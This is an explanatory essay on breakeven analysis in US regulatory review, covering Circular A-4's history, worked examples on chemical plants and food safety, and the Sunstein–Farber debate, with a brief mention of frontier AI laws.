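# Breakeven analysis for regulations that aim to prevent catastrophes, and its use for frontier AI rules

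## What breakeven analysis is and when US regulators use it

Breakeven analysis is a method for judging a regulation when analysts can estimate its costs but cannot put a money value on what it prevents. Analysts work out the smallest benefit that would equal the costs, rather than estimating the benefits directly as they would in an ordinary benefit-cost analysis. Somebody then has to judge whether the rule is likely to do that much good. Official US guidance also calls the method threshold analysis.

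Suppose a regulator wants water utilities to fit manual overrides to the equipment that adds chemicals to drinking water, so that an intruder in the computer system cannot poison a town. Engineers can work out that the overrides would cost $30 million a year, but nobody knows how often such attacks would succeed without the rule, or how many of them the overrides would stop. A breakeven analysis calculates how much harm the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. In dollars, the answer is trivially $30 million a year, on average. If a successful attack would do about $600 million of damage, the rule would have to prevent an average of one attack every twenty years, and a water engineer or an intelligence analyst can have an opinion about whether it would. Both numbers are breakeven values, not forecasts of what the rule will achieve.

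Frontier AI laws, which place duties on the developers of the most capable AI models because of possible catastrophic harm, pose the same problem. Analysts can at least try to estimate what developers will spend to comply, but they have much less evidence about the catastrophes the laws aim to prevent.

### How benefits came to need justifying

American regulators do this kind of arithmetic because presidents have ordered them to. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required a regulation's benefits to outweigh its costs. People who have overseen this work disagree about how far back it goes. Richard Revesz, who headed the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) under Joe Biden, traces it to Franklin Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson. Graham and Noe (2026), who both served at OIRA under George W. Bush, reply in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* that this account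 gives Reagan too little credit. But they agree with Revesz that presidents of both parties have wanted the analysis.

Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton issued on September 30, 1993, governs today. It kept the requirement to analyze costs and benefits, but changed the test from whether benefits "outweigh" costs to whether they "justify" them. An agency may adopt a rule only on "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". This wording leaves room for effects that no one has quantified, and the order explicitly counts qualitative costs and benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". An agency that cannot show $30 million of benefits can therefore use breakeven analysis to try to show that it is reasonable to believe in them.

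When an agency drafts a big enough rule, it also prepares a regulatory impact analysis, a study of the rule's costs, its benefits and the alternatives to it. According to the Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of official answers to common questions, a rule is big enough if its benefits, costs or transfers alone reach $100 million in any one year, or if it materially harms, for instance, a sector of the economy, jobs or public health. Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but Donald Trump revoked that change in January 2025, restoring the lower figure. The invented water rule would cost too little to qualify on costs alone, but an agency that expected large benefits might still have to prepare the analysis.

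The agency sends the rule and the analysis to OIRA, part of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA's staff check the analysis against OMB's guidance, Circular A-4. When OMB issued the first version in 2003, it warned agencies that it might return a rule whose analysis fell short. For decades, the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, were not subject to this review. Trump brought them in by executive order in February 2025, a step that Graham and Noe say had long had support in both parties.

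### Benefits with a price, benefits with a number, and the rest

An analyst can report a benefit in three ways. She states a monetized benefit in dollars. She states a quantified but unmonetized benefit in other units, such as lives saved or tons of pollution avoided. She describes an unquantified benefit only in words, because she has no defensible number for it.

All three treatments can appear in one document. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), published in October, concerns a proposal to change emission standards for oil and gas sites. Its summary has one table of gains in dollars and another of the extra emissions that the agency projects from 2027 to 2050, and a later chapter discusses the provisions that the agency did not quantify. Because the proposal loosens existing duties, the hard-to-price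 items are harms, but the accounting problem is the same.

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), a revision that is no longer in force, gives the fullest official explanation of why some effects of regulations are left without a dollar value. The reasons it lists fall into two groups.

Some obstacles to quantifying a rule's benefits are practical. The analyst knows what to measure but lacks the data, or the data exist but would cost more to collect than the answer is worth. OMB's examples include highway safety measures and rules to keep out contraband, where technical analysis may not show how much good a measure does. Sabotage of the water supply also presents a practical obstacle, because an analyst could put a dollar value on much of the harm after an attack but doesn't know how often attacks would occur.

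Some benefits are also hard to price in principle. Analysts normally value a benefit by what people would pay for it, or their willingness to pay. OMB held that this cannot fully capture human dignity, civil rights or justice, because these may have value beyond the welfare they bring to anyone. Willingness to pay is also a poor measure for young children, because researchers can learn what parents would pay for a child's safety but generally not what the child would pay.

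A breakeven value has a different use in each of the two groups. When data are missing, it stands in for an estimate that better evidence could one day supply, so the person judging it can look for evidence. When the benefit is dignity, that person has to make a value judgment. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and lets 5,000 wheelchair users enter public buildings unaided. It breaks even if that access is worth $2,000 per person per year. An official may or may not find it obviously worth that much, but no later study will show whether that judgment was correct.

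OMB also distinguished effects that are hard to quantify from effects that are merely uncertain. An uncertain effect may or may not happen, but analysts know something about its probability, as they do with floods on a well-measured river. They can multiply that probability by the damage and report an expected loss. Breakeven analysis becomes useful when the probability is unknown. Many catastrophic risks are both uncertain and hard to quantify.

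### The price of a statistical life

Agencies routinely monetize even deaths, using the value of a statistical life, the dollar amount assigned to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, or from the extra wages they accept for small increases. The Department of Transportation's guidance sets it at $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 dollars.

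The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of a known person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to cut their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, then together they would pay $13.7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value includes more than lost earnings or hospital bills, because people pay partly to avoid pain and fear. OMB's 2003 circular gave a range of roughly $1 million to $10 million for this value in most of the studies then available.

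Breakeven analysis uses the figure to convert a rule's cost into the number of deaths it would need to prevent. At $13.7 million a death, the water rule covers its cost if it prevents a little over two expected deaths a year, before counting illness or property damage. An analyst can calculate this threshold without knowing how many deaths the rule will actually prevent.

### What OMB told agencies in 2003

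OMB issued the first Circular A-4 on September 17, 2003. It told agencies that the changes from earlier guidance included a more systematic treatment of qualitative benefits and costs. The circular contains a short but important passage on threshold analysis.

According to OMB, when important effects have no money value, the option with the largest monetized net benefit (benefits minus costs) is not necessarily the best one, and the analyst has to use professional judgment about how much those effects matter. If they are likely to be important, the analyst should carry out a threshold analysis to answer this question: "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule would yield zero net benefits? Agencies should also indicate, where possible, which unquantified effects matter most, and why.

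The wording presupposes that the analyst has already counted everything that can be quantified. If the water overrides also saved utilities $5 million a year in maintenance, the unquantified security benefit would have to cover only the remaining $25 million.

In a parenthesis, OMB also asked how large the unquantified costs would need to be to bring net benefits to zero. For example, a licensing rule might have monetized benefits of $80 million a year and monetized costs of $50 million, but also discourage firms from trying new production methods, an effect nobody can price. The rule is worthwhile only if the lost innovation is worth less than $30 million a year. Opponents of a rule can use this question as readily as supporters can use the one about unquantified benefits. An agency that tests uncertain benefits but not uncertain costs has done only part of what the circular calls for.

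The passage explains how an agency can find the number but gives little guidance on deciding whether it is believable. The underlying difficulty is combining priced and unpriced effects. Law professor Daniel Farber wrote in Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) that this may simply be a value judgment for the president and the president's appointees, and that it is an open question whether analysts can help them make it. Breakeven analysis is one way analysts try to help with that judgment.

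### The 2023 revision and its short life

OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023 and the final text that November. Febrizio, Hay and Xie note in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that these were the first changes OMB had proposed in the circular's twenty years. The new passage on breakeven analysis was longer than the old one but weaker on one point. In 2003, OMB told analysts that they "should" carry out a threshold analysis, but in 2023 it told them that one "may be considered".

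In most other respects, the revision broadened the method. It replaced the term "non-quantified" effects with "non-monetized" effects, which made clear that the method covered benefits an agency could quantify but not value in dollars. It also let analysts ask when a different version of a rule would become the better choice, as well as when the rule's net benefits would reach zero. This matters because agencies usually choose among several versions, and the strictest may have positive net benefits while a milder one does more good for the money.

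OMB also dealt with cases where two numbers are missing. In its example, a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million, which leaves a gap of $10 million. Pollution also makes 100,000 people ill for an average of two days a year, but the agency does not know what share of those 200,000 sick days the rule would prevent, or what avoiding one is worth. If the rule prevented all of them, it would break even at a value of $50 a day. If it prevented a tenth, each day would have to be worth $500. Many combinations of the two numbers would break even, and OMB suggested plotting them as a curve that separates positive net benefits from negative ones.

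For catastrophes, the revision recommended framing breakeven analysis in terms of probability. An agency may have a fair idea of the damage a disaster would do but almost no idea how much a rule would lower its probability. The agency can then calculate how large that reduction would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. OMB warned agencies not to give the impression that they know whether net benefits are positive when they cannot know.

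In comments on the draft, the economist Kenkel praised many of the updates but objected that the new treatment of non-monetized benefits and costs, among other subjects, departed from standard benefit-cost analysis, which is meant to test whether a rule corrects a market failure and makes the economy more efficient.

The argument soon stopped mattering in practice because the Trump administration revoked the 2023 circular. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, had prompted the revision. On January 31 he signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the circular and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so on February 12 in memorandum M-25-15. Accounts differ on the month because some date the change from the order and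 others from OMB's memorandum; Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* gives January.

The 2003 text appears to have stayed in force since. The White House list of OMB memoranda, whose latest entry dates from June 24, 2026, includes nothing further on Circular A-4. OIRA also still requires cost-benefit analysis. In November 2026, Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reported an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center for exempting tax and transfer rules from that requirement. They would not need to argue for an exemption if the requirement had ended. Some specialists still want the circular updated. Cordes (2026), who was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports an update with reservations in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

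In late 2026, an agency writing a rule to prevent a catastrophe is under the firmer 2003 instruction to do a threshold analysis, but it must work without the later advice on how to do one for a catastrophe. The 2003 wording does not prevent the agency from expressing the breakeven value as a probability.

A new rule also faces a second test, which breakeven analysis does not help it pass. As OIRA's acting administrator, Clark (2025) confirmed in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that Executive Order 12866 remains the primary order and that benefits must still justify costs. But Executive Order 14192 adds a budget that counts only costs. For each significant new rule that imposes costs, an agency must identify ten existing rules to repeal and offset the new costs with savings, unless the law forbids it or an exemption applies. A rule could comfortably clear its breakeven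 value and still fail this test because the agency has not identified ten rules to repeal. The order exempts national security and homeland security regulations, but Clark read the exemption narrowly. Security must be the rule's primary direct benefit, and the agency and OIRA must also agree either that there is good cause to skip the usual public comment or, for other kinds of rules such as guidance, that applying the order would be impracticable or against the public interest.

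## How the breakeven calculation works

The arithmetic of a breakeven analysis is easy, but the answer depends heavily on choices the analyst makes beforehand. A hypothetical rule illustrates these choices. Suppose a regulator wants chemical plants that store a toxic gas to install automatic shutoff valves and leak sensors, at a cost to the industry of $60 million a year. The rule aims to prevent a large release near a town, which would cost $3 billion. About $1.4 billion of that is for 100 deaths, at $13.7 million each, and the rest is for injuries, evacuation and lost production. Nobody has good evidence on how much the equipment would lower the chance of a release.

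### Turning the costs into a yearly figure

The plants would spend $211 million on equipment at the start, then $30 million a year on staff and maintenance. To compare this spending with a yearly chance of an accident, the analyst converts the equipment spending into equal yearly payments, which economists call annualizing. The $60 million is therefore a yearly equivalent, and the plants would not pay that amount in any one year.

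Annualizing relies on discounting, which Wodajo, Wielgus and Grasso (2025), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a guide for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, describe as converting future sums of money into their present value. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year, because its owner can invest it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 7%, $1.07 due in a year is worth $1 now. A one-off cost K, spread over n years at a discount rate r, is equivalent to a yearly payment of

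K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For $211 million over ten years at 7%, the formula gives about $30 million a year. Adding the running costs brings the total to $60 million a year.

The annual cost depends on the discount rate and the time period. At 3%, the rule costs about $55 million a year. At 7% over twenty years, it costs about $50 million a year, because the plants use the same equipment for longer. OIRA's primer on regulatory impact analysis allows an agency to use the life of the equipment as the time period when a rule requires large up-front investment, but it also tells agencies not to look further ahead than they can reasonably predict.

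Timing affects the benefits too. If the equipment gave no protection until the fourth year, seven years of benefits would have to cover ten years of costs, and those benefits would come later. At a 7% discount rate, the rule would need to prevent about $96 million of losses in each protected year to break even. An analyst who compares the $60 million annualized cost with the benefits of a typical later year will underestimate the losses the rule must prevent.

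### Solving for the missing number

Let C be the yearly cost, L the loss from one accident, and d the risk reduction, meaning the fall in the yearly probability of an accident. In an average year the rule prevents losses of d × L, so it breaks even when

d × L = C

The analyst rearranges this equation to find whichever number she lacks. If engineers can estimate the risk reduction but nobody knows how bad an accident would be, she solves for the loss:

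required loss = C / d

Suppose the engineers expect the rule to cut the yearly risk of an accident from 5% to 4%. An accident would then have to cost at least $6 billion for the rule to break even.

In the chemical-plant case she knows the loss but not the risk reduction, so she solves for the latter:

required risk reduction = C / L

Dividing $60 million by $3 billion gives 0.02, or 2 percentage points a year, so the rule would have to prevent one accident every fifty years on average.

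It is hard to say whether 2 percentage points is a lot without knowing how much risk there was to begin with. Let p be the baseline risk, the yearly probability of an accident if the regulator does not adopt the rule. Dividing the required risk reduction by p gives the share of the risk that the rule would have to remove:

required effectiveness = C / (p × L)

To break even, the rule has to remove 40% of the risk if the baseline risk is 5%. If the baseline risk is 1%, it would have to remove 200% of the risk, which is impossible.

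The denominator of the last formula, p × L, is the expected annual loss without the rule. It is $150 million at a baseline risk of 5% and $30 million at 1%. At 1%, a rule that costs $60 million a year cannot break even, however well the valves work. The baseline risk must be at least 2% for this rule to break even.

These formulas assume that the rule changes only the probability of an accident, but shutoff valves might also make any remaining accidents less severe. If the rule cut the yearly risk from 5% to 4% and the loss from $3 billion to $2 billion, the expected yearly loss would fall from $150 million to $80 million. The $70 million saved each year would more than cover the rule's cost, even though the probability would fall by only one percentage point. For rules like this, effectiveness is better defined as the share of the expected loss that the rule removes, which leaves the 40%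 threshold unchanged.

### Subtracting what already has a price

Suppose the leak sensors also catch small faults early and so save the plants $20 million a year in unplanned shutdowns. As with the water utilities' maintenance savings, the analyst first subtracts these savings from the cost, so C falls to $40 million. The required risk reduction falls from 2 percentage points to 1.33. At a baseline risk of 5%, the rule now has to be only 27% effective to break even. At a baseline risk of 1%, it would still have to be 133% effective, which is impossible.

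Unquantified costs increase the benefits a rule needs to break even. If the rule also discouraged firms from building safer plants, at an unknown yearly cost X, it would have to prevent accidents worth $40 million plus X a year.

The analyst must also account for what would have happened anyway. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the EPA defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the regulation, which may differ a good deal from the world today. The EPA generally lets analysts include firms' voluntary actions in the baseline if the analysts expect firms to take them without the new rule.

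Suppose insurers are already pushing plants to fit sensors, and the yearly risk would fall from 5% to 3% without regulation. If the net cost stays at $40 million, the required effectiveness rises from 27% to 44%. But the rule should also cost less, because plants would have bought some of the sensors anyway. Lowering the baseline risk while still counting those sensors as a cost of the rule makes the rule look worse than it is, and leaving out their cost while keeping the baseline risk at 5% makes it look better.

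### When two numbers are missing

The EPA advises that breakeven analysis is most useful when only one value is missing, or when the missing value is a large or important one. For rare accidents, though, analysts are often unsure of both the baseline risk and the loss. They can then calculate the required effectiveness for many combinations of the two and set out the results in a two-way table. For the chemical-plant rule, with its net cost of $40 million a year, the table looks like this:

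| Loss from one accident | Baseline risk 1% a year | Baseline risk 2% | Baseline risk 5% | Baseline risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 400% (impossible) | 200% (impossible) | 80% | 40% |
| $3 billion | 133% (impossible) | 67% | 27% | 13% |
| $6 billion | 67% | 33% | 13% | 7% |
| $10 billion | 40% | 20% | 8% | 4% |

The breakeven figure is 40% both for a $1 billion accident with a 10% yearly risk and for a $10 billion accident with a 1% yearly risk. Only the product of the probability and the loss matters, so a tenfold error in the probability distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in the loss.

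The table can also narrow a disagreement. If everyone accepts that the risk is between 2% and 5% and the loss is between $3 billion and $6 billion, the relevant cells give a required effectiveness between 13% and 67%. The parties can then argue about whether the valves and sensors are that effective.

Costs are also uncertain, so an analyst should report a range for the breakeven value. Suppose the net cost is between $30 million and $60 million a year and the loss is between $2 billion and $5 billion. Pairing the lowest cost with the highest loss gives a required risk reduction of 0.6 percentage points, and pairing the highest cost with the lowest loss gives 3 points. The central estimate is still 1.33 points. The EPA warns that combining extreme values can produce an unlikely scenario, and wants analysts to describe how plausible the combination is. Otherwise, readers may give 0.6 and 3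 as much weight as the central estimate.

A range of breakeven values reflects the analyst's uncertainty about costs and losses. It does not give the probability that the rule will break even, because the rule's effect remains unknown. In ordinary sensitivity analysis, the analyst has some idea of an input's likely values, so she can check whether the "switch point", where net benefits change sign, falls among them or far outside them. In breakeven analysis, as the EPA points out, she has no such distribution to compare with the breakeven value.

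### Several kinds of harm at once

Most safety rules prevent more than one kind of harm. Suppose the valves would also stop some small leaks, each of which does $20 million of damage. If the rule prevents n small leaks a year, it breaks even when

(d × $3 billion) + (n × $20 million) = $40 million

If the rule prevents no small leaks, it has to cut the risk of a large release by 1.33 percentage points to break even. Preventing one small leak a year halves that requirement to 0.67 points, and preventing two covers the rule's cost even if it does nothing about large releases. The EPA calls the set of combinations at which benefits equal costs a "break-even frontier", and adds that analysts may find it difficult to tell which points on the frontier are relevant to the decision.

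Analysts can avoid the frontier by assuming that the rule reduces every kind of harm by the same proportion. This again leaves only one unknown, but the answer may depend on that assumption more than readers realize.

### The FDA's food-facility rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this in 2015 for a rule that requires food factories and warehouses to analyze the hazards in their food and put controls in place to prevent them. The FDA's regulatory impact analysis, *FSMA Final Rulemaking for Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Hazard Analysis*, put the cost to American facilities at $382 million a year, annualized over ten years at a 7% discount rate.

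Expected spending was much less even, at $63 million in the first year, $782 million in the second, $465 million in the third, and $356 million a year after that. Using a 3% rate instead changed the annualized cost by only $1 million, because recurring costs make up most of the total.

The FDA had no independent studies showing how much illness such controls would prevent across the food industry. It tried to estimate the benefits by consulting experts inside and outside the agency, and by comparing illness before and after earlier food-safety regulation, but the results were very uncertain. It did have an estimate that foods covered by the rule caused about 903,000 illnesses a year, at a cost to the public of about $2.2 billion. Dividing $382 million by $2.2 billion gives about 17%, so to break even the rule would have to prevent that share of the illnesses, or about 157,000 a year.

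The 903,000 figure relies heavily on estimation. The FDA's records for 2003 to 2012 contained only 4,314 illnesses from outbreaks linked to these foods, or about 431 a year. For each germ, the agency calculated the share of recorded outbreak illnesses that came from FDA-regulated processed foods, then multiplied a published estimate of all cases in the country by that share. It then added four illnesses with no identified cause for every one with a known cause, plus about 43,000 allergic reactions.

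The illnesses also differ greatly in how much harm they do. The FDA valued a case of listeria, a bacterial infection that often kills, at about $1.57 million, and an illness with no identified cause at $429. At those values, preventing about 243 listeria cases a year would cover the rule's domestic cost, but preventing all 688,000 illnesses with no identified cause would not, because together they cost only $295 million.

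Preventing 157,000 illnesses is therefore the breakeven value only if the rule reduces every type of illness by the same proportion. If an analyst left out the unidentified illnesses, the rule would need to prevent only about 42,000 illnesses, but the required share of the dollar burden would rise only slightly, from 17% to about 20%. When harms vary this much in severity, the share of total damage is a more robust measure than the number of cases.

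The FDA gave a second estimate that includes the cost to foreign facilities, another $820 million a year. On that estimate, the rule has to prevent about 490,000 illnesses a year, or 55% of the total, to break even. Under the EPA's guidelines, an analyst who counts a group's costs should count its benefits too. The FDA counted only illnesses in the United States, so the 17% figure, which excludes foreign facilities' costs, is more consistent. But foreign producers could pass some of their costs on to American shoppers through higher prices, and to that extent 17% is too low.

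It may also be too low because it omits some of the cost of another rule the FDA was preparing, which would make importers check their foreign suppliers. The agency expected that rule to produce no benefits of its own, only to make the other food-safety rules work better. It acknowledged that some of the rule's cost therefore belonged in this calculation, but had no estimate of how much.

### Testing each added requirement

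A rule can break even as a whole and still contain requirements that are not worth their cost. OIRA tells agencies in its primer to compare their preferred option with at least one stricter and one less strict alternative, and to analyze distinct provisions separately. For a breakeven analysis, this means calculating what each added requirement would have to achieve, beyond the ones before it, to justify its cost.

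Suppose the chemical-plant regulator could require the valves alone, the valves and sensors together, or both plus double-walled storage tanks. The valves cost $15 million a year. The sensors cost $45 million but save $20 million in shutdowns, so their net cost is $25 million. The tanks add another $30 million.

| Version of the rule | Net cost a year | Required risk reduction for the whole rule | Required extra reduction from the added equipment |
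|---|---|---|---|
| Valves only | $15 million | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Valves and sensors | $40 million | 1.33 points | 0.83 points |
| Valves, sensors and tanks | $70 million | 2.33 points | 1 point |

Now suppose engineers judge that the valves would cut the yearly risk by 1.5 percentage points, and that adding the sensors would bring the reduction to 2 points. The version with valves and sensors exceeds its breakeven value of 1.33 points. But the sensors add only 0.5 points, less than the 0.83 they need to break even. They cost a net $25 million a year and prevent $15 million of expected losses. The rule as a whole breaks even only because the valves' net benefits outweigh this $10 million loss. Dropping the sensors would raise the rule's net benefits from $20 million a year to $30 million.

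If the engineers thought the tanks would bring the total reduction to 2.2 points, the strictest version would fail both tests.

The FDA's cost figures allow a similar calculation. The food-facility rule as first proposed would have cost American facilities $206 million a year. A supplemental proposal added $141 million, mostly for testing products and checking suppliers, and the final rule added $35 million for training. If every illness falls in the same proportion, the original proposal had to prevent about 9% of the total burden of illness to cover its cost. The supplemental requirements had to prevent another 6%, and the training between 1% and 2%. Evidence that the whole rule prevents 20% of the burden would show that the rule covers its domestic cost, but not that the training covers its own.

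A rule's provisions are hard to evaluate separately when they affect one another. The FDA described its requirements as an interrelated system, in which some provisions partly substitute for one another and others work better together. If product testing and supplier checks catch the same contaminated ingredient, whichever the analyst adds second will appear to achieve little. A leak sensor that triggers a shutoff valve may achieve almost nothing without the valve. In such cases the analyst should compare workable packages of requirements and also try adding the requirements in a different order.

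## How to judge whether a rule clears its breakeven value

A regulator may know that her rule must prevent 56 deaths a year to break even, but have no good estimate of how many it would prevent. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, tried to explain how officials can decide whether such a rule will break even. He had run OIRA, where such cases came up often, from 2009 to 2012, and he thought agencies used breakeven analysis widely without having worked out when it helps.

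### Upper and lower bounds

Sunstein's main suggestion is to look for bounds. If the least a rule could plausibly achieve is more than its breakeven value, the official can adopt it without knowing exactly how well it will work. If the most it could achieve is less, she can reject it. Sunstein's later article *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015) gives the example of a $500 million rule that would save between 60 and 250 lives a year. At about $9 million a life, the usual figure at the time, the rule breaks even at 56 lives, so it passes wherever in that range the true number lies.

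Each bound in that example is a point estimate, or single number, but sometimes the agency's pessimistic forecast is itself a range. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and the pessimistic forecast of its benefits ranges from $80 million to $300 million. The low end is less than the cost. But if the agency assigns a one-in-four chance to $80 million and a three-in-four chance to $300 million, the expected benefit is $245 million, so the rule passes even under the pessimistic forecast.

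In 2012, the Justice Department set standards to prevent rape in prisons and jails, at a cost of $468.5 million a year. It valued preventing the most serious abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile, based on a survey of what people would pay to prevent a rape and on the compensation that courts award to victims. The Department did not estimate how many assaults the standards would prevent, but it calculated that they would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year. Sunstein puts the total number of victims at 260,000 a year, so the standards had to reduce it by about 0.6%.

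The dollar values are questionable. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, pointed out that they imply a person would accept an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of rape each year for about $4,000 more in pay. But the conclusion hardly depends on the dollar values, because even if the Department had overvalued each case tenfold, the standards would need to be only about 6% effective. Sunstein himself complained that the Department never explained why it expected to prevent at least 1,671 cases. The conclusion therefore depends on judging that a program costing nearly half a billion dollars a year would stop more than one assault in 160, which most people would accept.

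Several commenters urged the Department to adopt stricter standards because the proposed ones cleared their breakeven value so easily, but the Department declined. Farber thinks breakeven analysis makes it easier to reject stricter standards, because it frames the choice as the proposed rule or no rule. An agency could avoid this problem by calculating a separate breakeven value for each added requirement, but it has to choose to do so.

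Farber accepted that bounds are useful when an agency has good grounds for them, since putting a risk between 10% and 20% is easier than putting it at 15%. But he worried that officials might set the bounds by instinct, because agencies turn to breakeven analysis when their evidence is poor. Members of a close-knit group tend to dismiss unlikely disasters, and each year without one makes them more confident. His examples include officials who did not anticipate that terrorists would fly airliners into buildings, or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown.

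Dismissing unlikely outcomes can reverse the result. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and has a 95% chance of preventing $40 million of harm a year and a 5% chance of preventing $2 billion a year. The rule will most likely cost more than it saves, but its expected benefit is $138 million a year. An analyst who leaves out the 5% case as too unlikely will set the upper bound at $40 million and reject a rule that is worth adopting.

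The same biases would affect any method that relies on officials' judgment, including purely descriptive ones. Publishing a breakeven value at least lets outsiders compare it with their own bounds. But Farber is right that officials shouldn't compare the breakeven value with the most likely benefit alone. They should use the expected benefit, as Sunstein's framework allows, and say which disasters they left out.

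### Borrowing a price from another benefit

Sunstein suggested that an agency with no bound for a benefit borrow one from a benefit that already has a monetary value. The value of a statistical life can serve as a ceiling for harms short of death. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, illustrated this with a rule that would prevent 100 cases of partial paralysis. If preventing 100 deaths is worth $900 million, preventing those cases is presumably worth less, so the rule would fail if it cost $1.2 billion and had no other benefits. Agencies have also priced many lesser harms. The EPA valued a nonfatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430.

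Sunstein tried a similar approach on a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected costs of $546 million to $620 million and monetized benefits of $265 million to $396 million, which left a gap of roughly $200 million. Many of the people whom reversing cars kill are small children, and Sunstein cited research suggesting that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure. Using that number adds $45 million. He then supposed that easier driving and parking are worth at least $30 a car. Across six million cars, this adds $180 million and closes the gap. (A draft of his article has 60,000 cars, but the total he gives requires six million.)

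Most of the added benefit comes from the floor of $30 a car, which Sunstein assumed rather than calculated from benefits that had been given a dollar value. A camera would have cost about $45 for many cars, and Sunstein asked why so many buyers seemed unwilling to pay that. He suggested that drivers may learn what a camera is worth only once they have one. That is possible, but a skeptic could just as easily set the floor at $5 a car, which would leave the rule about $125 million short of breakeven.

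Farber objected to the comparisons themselves. Sunstein had written that it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter, or a modest improvement in water quality, as highly as a human life. But the value of a statistical life reflects the pay workers accept for running small risks, whereas the value of an otter depends on such things as tourism, its role in the ecosystem and how much people dislike its suffering. Farber called this "comparing the weight of an apple with the color of an orange". A modest improvement in a large body of water could easily be worth more than $9 million to a commercial fishery.

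The objection is much stronger for otters than for injuries. People will pay to avoid both paralysis and death themselves, so economists can measure the two harms in the same way, and it is reasonable to expect one to cost less than the other. Lakes and lives have no such common scale. Sunstein doubted that an agency could defend spending $200 million on modest improvements to twenty small lakes of little recreational importance, because that comes to $10 million a lake. Sinden replied that this might be a fair price if the lakes breed dragonflies that keep mosquitoes away from a nearby city. An official would need to know more about the lakes to tell who is right.

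### When the breakeven value falls between the bounds

Sunstein described a rule that gives people in wheelchairs easier access to bathrooms, with monetized costs of $600 million a year and monetized benefits of $400 million. If the rule helps 200,000 employees, it breaks even when the access, and the dignity that goes with it, is worth $1,000 a year to each of them. The lower bound on what the access is worth to each person is above zero, and the upper bound is $9 million if an official uses the value of a statistical life, but neither bound helps here. Sunstein thought the case would be much easier if the breakeven value were $200 or $10 million a person, but he did not think the answer at $1,000 was self-evident.

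The Justice Department made a real rule of this kind look easier to justify by spreading its cost over individual uses. It calculated that wider toilet rooms with outward-swinging doors would break even if disabled people valued each use at just under 5 cents beyond the benefits already counted. For rooms with inward-swinging doors, which cost more to alter and serve fewer people, the figure was about $2.20. For someone who uses such a room twice a day for 300 working days, or 600 times a year, these small amounts add up to about $29 and $1,320 a year, and it is not obvious that the extra benefit is worth the larger sum.

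Sunstein warned against dividing a rule's cost into amounts so small that nobody objects to them. A draft of his article accidentally illustrates the problem by putting the cost of a rule that takes $3 a day from every American at over $3 billion a year. The actual cost would be about $350 billion.

Farber returned to this problem in a 2022 Legal Planet post, using the example of a project that has net monetized benefits of $5 million but will kill a thousand sea otters. An official might balk at paying $5 million to save the otters, or $5,000 for each one, yet think fifty cents from each of ten million people is reasonable, although the total is the same. An agency can limit this effect by reporting the breakeven value as a total, per beneficiary and per person paying.

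This will not show whether the access is worth $1,000. Farber's deeper objection is that breakeven analysis can make such a decision look like a calculation when it depends on the official's view of regulation. One administration worries more about burdens on business, another about fairness to disabled people, and voters can judge them on those priorities. If an agency announces only that its rule passed breakeven analysis, voters may not realize that anyone made a value judgment.

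Sunstein replies that officials cannot avoid putting a value on dignity, because they will either spend a particular sum to protect it or decline to, whether or not they do the arithmetic. If they publish the sum, others can argue with it. This is persuasive as long as the agency also admits that the final step is a judgment. Voters can hold an official responsible for a statement such as "We think this access is worth at least $1,000 a year to each person it helps."

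If an agency has neither bounds nor useful comparisons, Sunstein would have it publish a conditional justification, which states the assumptions under which the rule is worth its cost. He conceded that breakeven analysis may then be little more than a hunch. But readers can examine the assumptions, and the agency can check the factual ones against what happens after the rule takes effect.

### What else officials could use

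Farber thought agencies might do better with other methods, such as surveying the public about what a benefit is worth. Sunstein distrusts such surveys, partly because people tend to offer the same sum whether an environmental problem is large or small. Farber replied that officials who guess at the value of an otter are in effect surveying themselves, a tiny and unrepresentative sample. He thought agencies could estimate unknown probabilities by systematically questioning a wide range of outside experts, who are less likely to share the agency's blind spots.

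Farber also described a more formal approach, in which the official takes a weighted average of the best and worst forecasts. Suppose a rule costs $100 million, and two respectable theories predict benefits of $20 million and $500 million. If she puts 70% of the weight on the low forecast, the average is $164 million and she adopts the rule. She has to choose that weight by judgment, because the evidence doesn't determine it. She would adopt the rule at any weight below about 83%, so she is again comparing a judgment with a breakeven value.

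Other options use fewer numbers. The official could work through several detailed scenarios, which may make her think about outcomes she would otherwise dismiss. She could describe the uncertainty in words, as companies do in their annual reports. Or she could look for guidance in the law she is carrying out. For example, Congress called for "zero-tolerance" of prison rape, which Farber took as a reason to resolve doubts in favor of protection.

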